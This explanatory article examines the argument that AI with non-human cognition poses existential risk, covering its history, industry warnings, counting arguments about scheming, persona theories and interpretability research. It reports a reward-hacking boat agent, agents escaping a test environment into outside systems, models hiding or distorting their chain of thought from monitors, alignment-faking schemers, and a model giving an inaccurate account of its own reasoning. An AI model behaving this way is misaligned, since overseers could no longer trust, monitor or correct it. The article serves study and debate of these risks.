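# Existential risk from AI and robots that think unlike humans

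## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some arguments for this risk have little to do with how machines think. For example, a terrorist could use an obedient AI to design a pathogen. The argument from non-human cognition concerns systems that reason by processes unlike those of the human brain. Engineers are building such systems, and some will control robots as well as software. The argument is that such a system could become more powerful than humanity while pursuing goals no person would choose, and that people might not notice until they could no longer stop it.

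Cognition here means the processes by which a system takes in information, represents it, reasons and selects actions. The argument does not depend on whether any experience accompanies those processes. Many authors call an AI with non-human cognition an "alien mind". Pachocki (2026) used the phrase in the title of a warning, *An Alien Mind*, which drew wide attention because he is chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

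Few authors set out every step. Laid end to end, the steps are these:

1. AI systems will become powerful enough to decide what happens to humanity.
2. The cognition of these systems will differ from human cognition.
3. People therefore cannot assume that the systems share human goals, or that anyone could read what their goals are.
4. Some minds of this kind would act in ways that end humanity or permanently take its future out of its hands.
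5. Nobody can tell in advance which minds those are, and the loss would be irreversible, so people should take precautions before anyone has proved the danger.

Premise 3, that people cannot assume shared goals, is about the state of their evidence. A system could come out of a wholly unfamiliar process and still be benign. Premise 4 is only that some such minds would be lethal, and these may not include the ones companies actually build. Someone could therefore accept the first four steps and still think the danger remote. Much of the case for action depends on premise 5, a rule about how to act when the size of a danger is unknown. A reader who rejects that rule will not act differently on learning that machines are stranger than previously thought.

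### How developers build these systems

The leading AI systems of today are neural networks. A neural network consists of a very large number of simple arithmetic units joined by connections, and each connection carries a number, its weight. A unit multiplies the values that reach it by the weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome on. Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training program feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would make that error larger or smaller. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error:

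new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The procedure then repeats with the next example, and so on, an enormous number of times. In the first stage of training a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, developers use this procedure on vast quantities of text to teach the network to predict the next fragment of a passage. They call this stage pretraining. Developers choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of error, but the repeated adjustments determine everything else.

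In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error instead of copying model answers. A scoring rule assigns a number (the reward) to what the system does, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls an early case from OpenAI, where he worked before co-founding its rival Anthropic. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing videogame. They wanted it to finish the race, but they rewarded it for points. Instead of heading for the finish, the program steered the boat through a barrel worth many points, bounced it off some walls, set it on fire and drove through the barrel again, repeating this endlessly.

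Current "reasoning" models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reinforcement learning on the final results makes this reasoning more effective. Much of it is in ordinary language, so people can read it and look for signs of trouble.

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value. Pachocki divides it into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment means the system tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment means it holds to a set of high-level principles, and extends them sensibly, when instructions are unclear or conflicting or when the situation is new. A system could have goal alignment without value alignment, and Pachocki thinks value alignment matters more in the long run.

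### Four meanings of "alien"

Writers who call AI alien may mean quite different things by the word. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four meanings.

An AI can be alien in its abilities, with a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no human has. OpenAI's models of September 2026 are an example. Pachocki describes them as becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. Yet Fortune (2026), citing a companion post from OpenAI, reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention.

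An AI can be alien in its goals. The standard example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The goal is simple enough for a child to state, and it is alien only because no human being would put it above everything else.

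An AI can also come up with ideas that people had not thought of but can follow. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Artiles and others on an "alien space of science", meaning research directions that make sense scientifically but that existing research communities would be unlikely to propose. Once a model has written down such a hypothesis, a scientist can understand, test and reject it like any other.

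The strongest meaning concerns concepts that people cannot form at all. Any example has to be hypothetical. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity inside a network, can tell when it occurs, and can show that suppressing it changes the model's answers, but no description they try fits the cases in which it appears. The model would be using a distinction that the researchers could locate and manipulate but not describe. A concept would not qualify merely because a language has no word for it. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* (lighter blue) and *siniy* (darker blue) where English speakers can just say "blue", but an English speaker can learn the difference. Pierucci and colleagues stress that whether any trained model uses distinctions beyond human concepts is an open empirical question.

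The premises rely on these meanings to different degrees. For AI to decide humanity's fate (premise 1), it needs superior abilities, though Pachocki notes that it has to surpass only enough human capabilities, not all of them. Any of the four meanings would make premise 2 true, so that premise is easy to accept but not very informative on its own. In premise 3, the doubt about shared goals requires that non-human goals be possible. The doubt about reading an AI's goals does not, because even a familiar goal may be hard to find among a network's billions of weights. This ordinary opacity could make goals unreadable, as would concepts that people cannot form.

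Catastrophe (premise 4) requires great ability and a hostile or indifferent goal. The paperclip maker has both, though it uses only concepts that humans can understand. Unfamiliar ideas can add to the danger, because defenders prepare for the attacks they can imagine. The call for precaution (premise 5) rests on uncertainty and irreversibility, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Evidence that AI is "alien" in one sense is therefore not evidence that it is alien in the others. For example, learning whether a model reasons entirely in human concepts would not tell us whether it is dangerous or whether its goals are safe.

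### From Butler to Bostrom

The idea that machines might displace humanity is older than the computer. In June 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals are from simpler animals, with usefulness to humans in the role of natural selection. He wrote that people were creating their own successors and daily giving them a self-regulating power that would be to machines what intellect had been to humans.

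In his letter, Butler found the strangeness of machine minds reassuring. He predicted that humanity's machine successors would have no jealousy, avarice or ambition and would live in perpetual calm. People would be to them what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off, because the machines would depend on them for food, repair and reproduction. Butler saw that people might lose this protection if machines could reproduce by themselves. He closed by demanding that humanity destroy every machine immediately, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to say how much of the letter he meant, but it shows that someone can believe in powerful, unhuman minds without predicting extinction.

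Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in its timeline of early arguments. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which other authors usually date to 1965, described how machines could outstrip us. It considered a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

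This argument supports premise 1 without assuming anything about the machine's goals. Good's first sentence declares that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and his main purpose was not to warn. He called it the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later authors often drop that condition, as a book extract in Gizmodo points out. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to a passage in organism.earth's collection of his quotations. Nobody did, which is a reason to doubt confident timetables but doesn't undermine the reasoning about self-improvement.

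Robots became a serious part of the argument with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in Wired magazine by the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy's main concern was self-replication. He observed that a bomb explodes only once, while a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine could copy itself and get out of control. He expected computing power to make an intelligent robot possible by about 2030, and thought it only a small step from there to a robot species. To show how this might end, he quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted that placental mammals from the north displaced almost all of South America's marsupials after the Isthmus of Panama rose. Moravec argued that superior robots in a free market might likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Joy asked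 whether people shouldn't proceed with great caution if extinction was even a possible outcome.

That question is an early form of premise 5, but Joy reached it by considering replication and competition rather than foreign ways of thinking. The two lines in his essay that come closest to the latter are easy to misread. In one, Joy predicts that a robotic existence would not resemble a human one in any sense we understand, but he is writing about people who have transferred their own minds into machines. In the other, he quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and bomber who killed three people, who wrote that it is impossible to guess how machines might behave if left to make all their own decisions. Joy condemned Kaczynski but found some merit in the passage.

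Bostrom made the difference between AI and human minds central to the argument. In 2003 he argued that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives and might also be built quite unlike human minds. Such a system might avoid some human errors but make others that not even the most hapless person would make. He added that the first superintelligence could be unrivalled and able to thwart any attempt to stop it from pursuing its top goal. If a well-meaning team gave it the wrong goal, it might turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. His argument contains premises 2, 3 and 4 in outline.

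More surprisingly, he thought the way to minimize overall risk was probably to build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care. He reasoned that someone would probably build it sooner or later, and that once it existed, it could help with other existential risks, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. So a person can believe that machine minds may be alien and lethal and still oppose delaying their development.

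Bostrom gave the argument its fullest form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defends his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In an adaptation for Slate, reposted in part by the website Afflictor, he wrote that an AI could be "far less humanlike in its motivations than a green scaly space alien". An extraterrestrial would presumably have evolved, and evolved creatures can be expected to care about things like food, injury and offspring. An AI has no such ancestry. The comparison helps readers stop picturing a machine as a person in a metal case, but it does not establish what goals a machine would have after learning from human writing, an influence that differs from both evolution and the programmers Bostrom imagined.

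### Two warnings from inside the industry

Clark first gave his essay as a talk at a conference in Berkeley and published it in his newsletter in October 2025. He said that people are dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", though he does not use the word "alien". He based this partly on the training procedure described above, in which developers set up the right initial conditions and something grows that they could not have designed themselves. He also pointed to a jump in signs of situational awareness in Anthropic's latest model, meaning behaviour that suggests a model has registered what it is or that it is being tested. Clark granted that this might be play-acting rather than self-awareness, but said his point held either way, because something complicated was happening that its makers could neither fully explain nor predict.

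Clark's main illustration of the danger was the burning boat, and he saw no real difference between it and a language model trained on some imperfect measure of helpfulness. The case shows that training can reward something other than what the designers intended, but it is not evidence that the resulting cognition lies beyond human understanding, because anyone who knows the scoring rule can see at once why the program drove in circles. Clark called himself an optimist about both the pace of the technology and the prospects of aligning it, but also "deeply afraid". He asked for openness, with companies listening to the public's worries and people forcing them to publish data on problems such as misaligned systems.

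Pachocki's essay, which OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, explains the mechanism in more detail. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed", produced by repeating one simple optimization step with an immense amount of computing power. Researchers can discover small mechanisms inside the result, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they cannot describe its overall working in a way they fully understand. From this he draws the argument's central inference, that people cannot assume machine intelligence follows human principles by default, or extends them to new situations as a person would, because it comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence.

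Pierucci and colleagues place Pachocki under the first meaning of "alien", different abilities. That fits much of his essay, including his remark that machine and human intelligence are not directly comparable. But the inference just described is about principles and how they carry over to new cases, which is closer to the meaning that concerns goals. He never claims that models have concepts people cannot form. Fortune's interpretation, that AI is best understood as akin to an alien lifeform, is also stronger than what Pachocki wrote, since he refers to a mind and an intellect.

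AI's different origin removes one reason to expect it to follow human principles, but doesn't give a reason to expect inhuman ones. The origin is also partly human. AI is optimized by a process unlike evolution or upbringing, but the text used in that process comes largely from people, and Pachocki himself says that the result can simulate facets of human behaviour. His argument is stronger where he describes how present methods fail.

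One method rewards a model during reinforcement learning for behaviour that fits a written set of principles. Pachocki reports that this works well on average but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pachocki, these agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, yet took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. They had learned a principle but applied it less broadly than a conscientious person would. Another method tries to keep the model close to the well-behaved parts of its pretraining data. If further training pushes the model towards very hard objectives, however, it can learn to distort its respectable-sounding reasoning to fit the goal.

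Since no theory predicts how a model will generalize, OpenAI has relied on checking models, mainly by reading their chain of thought. The company tries to reward only the results of the reasoning, not the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this method. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. This bears directly on the second half of premise 3. Unwritten reasoning can't be read, even if it uses only concepts that humans can understand.

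Outsiders cannot check some of these claims. Pachocki bases his expectation that AI will increasingly drive its own development on internal results, and OpenAI itself judged GPT-6 Astra, its newest model at the time, to be significantly better aligned than its predecessor. Pachocki's access to systems that few others see makes his account more credible, but he also works for a firm that gains when people believe its products are powerful.

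He calls the difficulties with monitoring "not necessarily insurmountable", and he hopes to combine reading chains of thought with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity. He believes aligned AI could advance medicine and science and help defend against dangerous AI built by others, and he considers that need for defence the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly. But he thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

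## Why expect machine minds to differ from human ones?

Pachocki's case for expecting strange minds is based on the process that produces them, while an older case is based on how many kinds of mind there could be. The older case is very general because it does not depend on the details of any particular system, but this also makes it hard to derive predictions from it.

### The space of possible minds

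In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman (1984) argued against drawing a single line between things with minds and things without. He wanted researchers to explore the many mental skills of animals, people and machines, and the software-like designs underlying them. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote (quoted in Ball, 2022). In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes the minds that evolved on Earth, any extraterrestrial ones, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone could build.

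Sloman was proposing a research programme. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, used the same picture as a warning. He asked readers to imagine a huge map of possible minds on which all human beings fit inside one tiny circle. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many different designs could take in information, reason and act.
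2. All humans share one basic brain design and one evolutionary history, so they differ little from each other compared with what is possible.
3. Human minds therefore fill a small region of the space.
4. An AI could come from anywhere in the space.
5. So an AI will probably come from outside the human region.

Few people would dispute that many designs for minds are possible. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, tries to make the claim precise by treating every mind as a piece of software, and concludes that there are infinitely many. But this doesn't show that humanlike minds are a small part of the space of possible minds. There are also infinitely many humanlike programs, since anyone could keep adding idle instructions to one. To call the humanlike part small, we need some way to weigh one part of the space against another.

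A large space of possible minds also leaves open how alien a given AI would be. Mindplex's *The Astonishing Vastness of Mind Space* (2023), a popular version of the argument, describes a superintelligence as a sum of magnified human abilities plus an "alien extra", X. Whether people could live alongside it depends on X's share of the total. X could be large because so many kinds of mind are possible, but their number can't be used to estimate it.

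The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that a machine mind could come from anywhere in the space of possible minds to the claim that it will probably come from outside the human part of that space. This step works if every possible mind is equally likely to result. But engineers do not choose minds at random, so the argument needs an assumption about which minds training is likely to produce.

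### From possible minds to probable ones

Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs for a capable AI, of which 10 are humanlike and 990 are alien. If engineers picked one at random, the chance of a humanlike AI would be 1%. Now suppose they train the AI on human writing, and this makes each humanlike design 500 times as likely to result as each alien one. The humanlike designs then have a total weight of 10 × 500 = 5,000, against 990 for the alien ones. The chance of a humanlike AI rises to 5,000 ÷ 5,990, or about 83%, although the space has not changed. In general, with *h* humanlike designs, *a* alien designs and a bias of *w* towards each humanlike one:

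chance of a humanlike AI = (h × w) ÷ (h × w + a)

The two outcomes are equally likely when *w* equals *a* ÷ *h*, which is 99 here. The larger the alien region, the stronger a bias towards humanlike minds would have to be to make the outcomes equally likely. This calculation does not establish whether training has such a bias, and training could instead be biased towards alien minds.

Without knowing the process, one can't say what a random choice would be. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, and then a random line is drawn across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if the line's two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if a random point is chosen along a radius and the line is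 drawn through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if the line's midpoint is chosen at random within the circle. Each method treats a different quantity as equally likely to take any value. Similarly, someone could sample AIs by their goals, programs or weights, and there is no reason to expect the same answer each time.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the best-known attack on this kind of reasoning. It criticizes an argument about scheming that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in a report. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue its own later. The argument is that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any goal, because it would behave well in training whatever it wanted. There are therefore more possible schemers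 than non-schemers, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope respond with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers trained a network on just 992 problems in adding two numbers of up to four digits, and it learned to add numbers it had not seen. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, such problems, and each has 19,999 possible answers. That makes 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 ways to answer all the problems while getting those 992 right, and almost all of these ways get nearly every other sum wrong. By the logic of counting, the network should have learned one of the ways that fail on new sums.

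Some networks fit their training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. These networks scored almost perfectly on their training data but below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training in the same setting reached 98.5%, so training very strongly favors some of the solutions that fit its data over others. Belrose and Pope conclude that those solutions can't be treated as equally likely, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

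The main reply is that they counted the wrong things. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who answered them in the comments, argues that they should have counted the programs a system might run instead of the behaviours it might show, because a simple behaviour corresponds to many more programs than a complicated one. If programs are ten binary digits long, a simple rule that needs three digits leaves seven free, so 2⁷ = 128 programs implement it. A memorized table that needs all ten digits has only one program. With one simple rule and 100 memorized tables, the rule is one of 101 behaviours but accounts for 128 of the 228 programs. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will generalize, so the success of the adding network is no evidence against this method.

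Byrnes also argues that a network that adds incorrectly makes errors, which training corrects, while a capable schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal was. The training data would therefore give no reason to prefer one goal over another. In the earlier example, *w* would stay close to 1, and alien goals would be more likely because they outnumber the others. This is a good reply, but it assumes a system that already understands its situation and plans around it. Byrnes accepts that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if other considerations rule out that kind of scheming.

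Another reply, made in the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, is that uncertainty about the sampling process doesn't help much, because almost any process would rarely produce friendly goals unless someone had built very specific information into it. The post's author answers that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs. Yet evolution has produced many animals with legs, because legs are useful on land. Nobody knows how hard it would be to build a training process that makes AIs that don't kill people similarly common.

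Belrose and Pope are right that a raw count of possible goals is very weak evidence once something is known about the training process. But their evidence comes from tasks on which developers can check the answers, and a bias towards correct sums is not the same as a bias towards human goals. In a videogame experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin to random places in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem, which shows how much can depend on the data. The agent had learned a simple goal rather than one of the countless bizarre ones that fitted its training, but it was not the intended goal. People could correct it once they knew what to vary.

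### Training compared with evolution

If the process that produces a mind matters more than the space of possible minds, we need to compare how human minds and AI are made. Natural selection works on bodies. Genes mutate at random, and those that help their carriers survive and reproduce become more common. Genes build a brain, which then learns over a lifetime among other people. Gradient descent, the repeated adjustment of weights that trains a neural network, works on the network directly. It calculates each change to reduce the network's error on a set of data, whereas evolution relies on random mutation.

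The argument that machine minds will differ from human ones builds on Bostrom's point that an AI lacks the evolutionary history that gave humans their concerns. Hunger, fear, affection and a sense of fairness helped our ancestors survive, raise children and cooperate in groups. Training a neural network does not reward these feelings for the same reasons, so there is no evolutionary reason to expect an AI to have them.

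A neural network may still acquire the motives that evolution gave humans by learning from human text, even though the network itself never evolved. For example, it can better predict the next line of a grieving widow's letter if it tracks what grief makes people say. But a network could model a motive without acting on it, just as a detective can work out what a murderer wants without wanting it.

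Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares use evolution for nearly the opposite purpose. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of their work, they believe that AIs trained by anything like present methods will be fundamentally alien, with preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They support this with an analogy to natural selection. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people came to want things that merely used to go along with that, such as sex and sweet food. Many now use contraception, and South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.78 children per woman in 2022. Training an AI to be helpful might likewise leave it wanting something that only went along with helpfulness during training.

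This argument relies on a similarity between evolution and training, which both select for results without specifying motives. The previous argument relied on their differences. The two arguments are compatible, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If gradient descent turned out to control motives far more precisely than evolution does, the analogy would weaken, but machine minds would still have a different origin from human ones. The critics complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an extended metaphor rather than a theory that data could refute.

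Belrose and Pope object that the analogy makes the task look harder than it is. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots that are usually flies. Selection can't favour one aim over the other as long as the flies and dots occur together. Belrose and Pope think this doesn't matter, since the frog gets fed either way, and they say that training likewise only has to produce good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. That is reassuring as long as those situations resemble the training ones. If the frog were put in a tank of black pellets, what it was aiming at would matter a great deal. A powerful AI may change its surroundings, or face tasks for which nobody could prepare it.

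### A humanlike character, or an actor playing one?

The most developed argument that machine minds will resemble human ones starts from the human text they are trained on. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that an AI assistant is something like a character in a story that a language model writes. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the words of real people, fictional characters and fictional robots, and so learns to simulate many personas. In post-training, which then turns the text predictor into a product, developers reward helpful answers in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". They propose that this stage selects and refines one of the personas the network can already simulate.

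Drawing on their experience at Anthropic, the authors find its assistant, Claude, "shockingly human-like". They give two main reasons why training would reuse personas. First, post-training may teach relatively little that is new and mostly draw out abilities the network already has. Second, a network that can simulate people pursuing all sorts of goals already has a flexible way of pursuing goals, and adapting it is easier than learning another from scratch. They compare this to how evolution adapted the same bones in vertebrate forelimbs for different uses.

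The model predicts that each training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. This makes sense of an otherwise odd result. Researchers trained language models to write insecure computer code, and the models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is more likely than most to be malicious. When the researchers had the user explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader malice did not appear, even though the code was essentially the same.

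In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, mentioning a secret goal it must not reveal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips. The researchers think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would encourage this goal. It is the goal in Bostrom's example, so an apparently alien goal had come from human texts.

Some behaviour looks much less human. For example, language models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the author rather than the character. They reason that a novelist who doesn't know when water boils can't write a convincing physicist. This explanation is plausible, but it makes their model harder to refute, because unhuman behaviour can be put down to a faulty performance while humanlike behaviour still counts as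 support. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is often difficult to tell whether a behaviour supports the model. They also warn that the patterns a network reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret with present methods than the ones it forms later, which would make the evidence look more favourable to the model than it is.

The main rival is the "shoggoth" view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. On this view, the underlying network is itself an agent with its own, possibly inscrutable, goals. It plays the Assistant as an actor plays Hamlet, and could drop the role in unusual circumstances. At the other extreme, the "operating system" view treats the network as a neutral simulator with no more goals than the laws of physics, so all the goals belong to the character. An intermediate possibility is a "router" that chooses which persona to present.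 If developers trained an assistant to hold users' attention, it could learn to switch personas until one worked. The whole system would then pursue attention even if no persona had that goal.

Marks and colleagues offer some evidence on this dispute, though they do not think it settles much. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it continued the text as though it were part of a computer file, much as an ordinary text predictor might, instead of writing a poem. This counts against the idea that an agent with steady goals is behind every output.

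However, a coin-flip test suggests that the simulator is not entirely neutral. Researchers wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dice problem if a coin came up heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it came up tails. They then had the model finish the message, including the result of the flip. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the network gave the two results roughly equal odds across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

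Even if the persona model is right and AIs have humanlike intentions, they may not have human limits or human decency. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognizable traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. Such an AI would be easier to understand than a shoggoth, but it could still resemble the many characters in fiction and history who should not be given power.

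Marks and colleagues' model may also become less accurate. Networks that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning without human games to copy, so whatever goal-seeking they have did not come from a human persona. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give language models more opportunity to develop goals in this way. Training on unfamiliar data, such as genomes or industrial sensor readings, or on running equipment in hundreds of factories, might do the same. They found no decline in their model's predictive accuracy during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they consider it plausible that the model will become much less useful.

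### Would different minds arrive at the same concepts?

Another argument for similarity would apply even to an AI that had never seen human writing. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, much of the world has convenient summaries built into its structure, so very different minds will tend to form many of the same concepts. For example, temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict how hard a gas will push on a piston, without the position of every molecule. Any capable mind that studied gases would have reason to discover those quantities.

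*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence for the hypothesis that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks learn something about the world that casts them.

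A network represents each input, such as a photograph, as a long list of numbers, and inputs it treats as similar have similar lists. The numbers in one network have no direct counterpart in another, so Huh and colleagues compare the patterns of similarity. They take a photograph, find its *k* nearest neighbours in each network, and calculate the fraction that the two sets share. If each set has ten photographs and four appear in both, the score is 0.4. They then average the score over all the photographs.

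They applied this measure to 78 vision models with various designs, training goals and data sets. The models that performed well on a range of visual tasks represented photographs of places in similar ways, while the weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures a vision model represented as similar. This held even for models trained only on text or only on images.

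Huh and colleagues suggest that every additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, so a model that can do many tasks has fewer options. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to find the best option. They acknowledge that systems with different senses may never converge completely, since touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from the measuring tools. Some tools compare the overall shape of two sets of representations, which are lists of numbers. These tools give unrelated networks a similarity score roughly proportional to *d* ÷ *n*, where *d* is the length of the lists and *n* is the number of inputs. Larger networks tend to have longer lists, so with the same inputs they look more alike by chance.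 The nearest-neighbour measure has a chance score of *k* ÷ (*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours, whatever the length of the lists. With ten neighbours and 1,001 inputs, that is 1%.

Depth can also inflate measured similarity, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304 and therefore many more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that, for example, pictures no longer went with their own captions. They repeated the whole comparison on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling produced.

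After this correction, the convergence in overall shape largely disappeared. Models still matched on which inputs were near neighbours, even when one was a vision model and the other a language model, but not on the exact distances. This more modest claim is called the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on a nearest-neighbour measure, so the correction affects their original experiments less than it might seem, but it does undercut their larger claim of a single shared model of reality.

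*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical doubt similar to the puzzle about the frog. Finding matching patterns in two networks does not establish what those patterns represent. If two features of the world always occur together in the data, the networks' patterns may match perfectly, yet nobody can tell which feature either network tracks.

Agreement between models also doesn't show that they agree with people. Neural networks are trained by similar procedures, often on much of the same data, and human brains are not. This shared training could lead the networks to the same unhuman concepts. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two separately trained systems could converge on a distinction for which humans have no adequate description. The choice of test material also matters. Huh and colleagues looked for agreement using photographs that people had taken and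 captions that people had written, which already reflected human categories.

Extending the hypothesis to humans requires the further assumption that brains are converging on the same representation. Huh and colleagues cite studies that found substantial similarity between neural networks and brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a testable prediction from this assumption. If it is true, the factors that make models more like each other, such as size and competence, should also make them more like brains.

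Shared concepts would make an AI's goals easier to describe but would not ensure that they resemble ours, since a burglar and a homeowner can both understand locks and still have opposing goals. Whether an AI's goals resemble ours depends on what training rewards and which character or agent training produces.

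## How differently do today's systems think?

Researchers have measured both the behaviour and the internal workings of existing systems to find out how far they have departed from human thought, since general arguments about training aren't enough to answer this. Behaviour is easier to study, but it can mislead because different processes can produce the same result. A child and a pocket calculator both answer 95 when asked for 36 + 59, though they work it out differently.

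### How a language model adds

Researchers at Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model released in October 2024, when it does this sum (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). A single unit in such a network usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so watching units one at a time reveals little. The team therefore trained a second network to imitate much of the model's processing, using 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally, often for a reason people can recognize, such as a mention of Texas. The researchers mapped which features drove which others on the way to an answer, then tested the map by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether its answer changed as predicted.

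Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, adding 6 and 9 to get a sum ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Yet their map of this longer exchange contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues say the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through weight adjustments that favour any internal method that gets the right answer.

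The last-digit feature was also active in text that had little to do with arithmetic lessons. In one bibliography, the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which a person would probably have looked up. The model correctly predicted 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds a 9 to a 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

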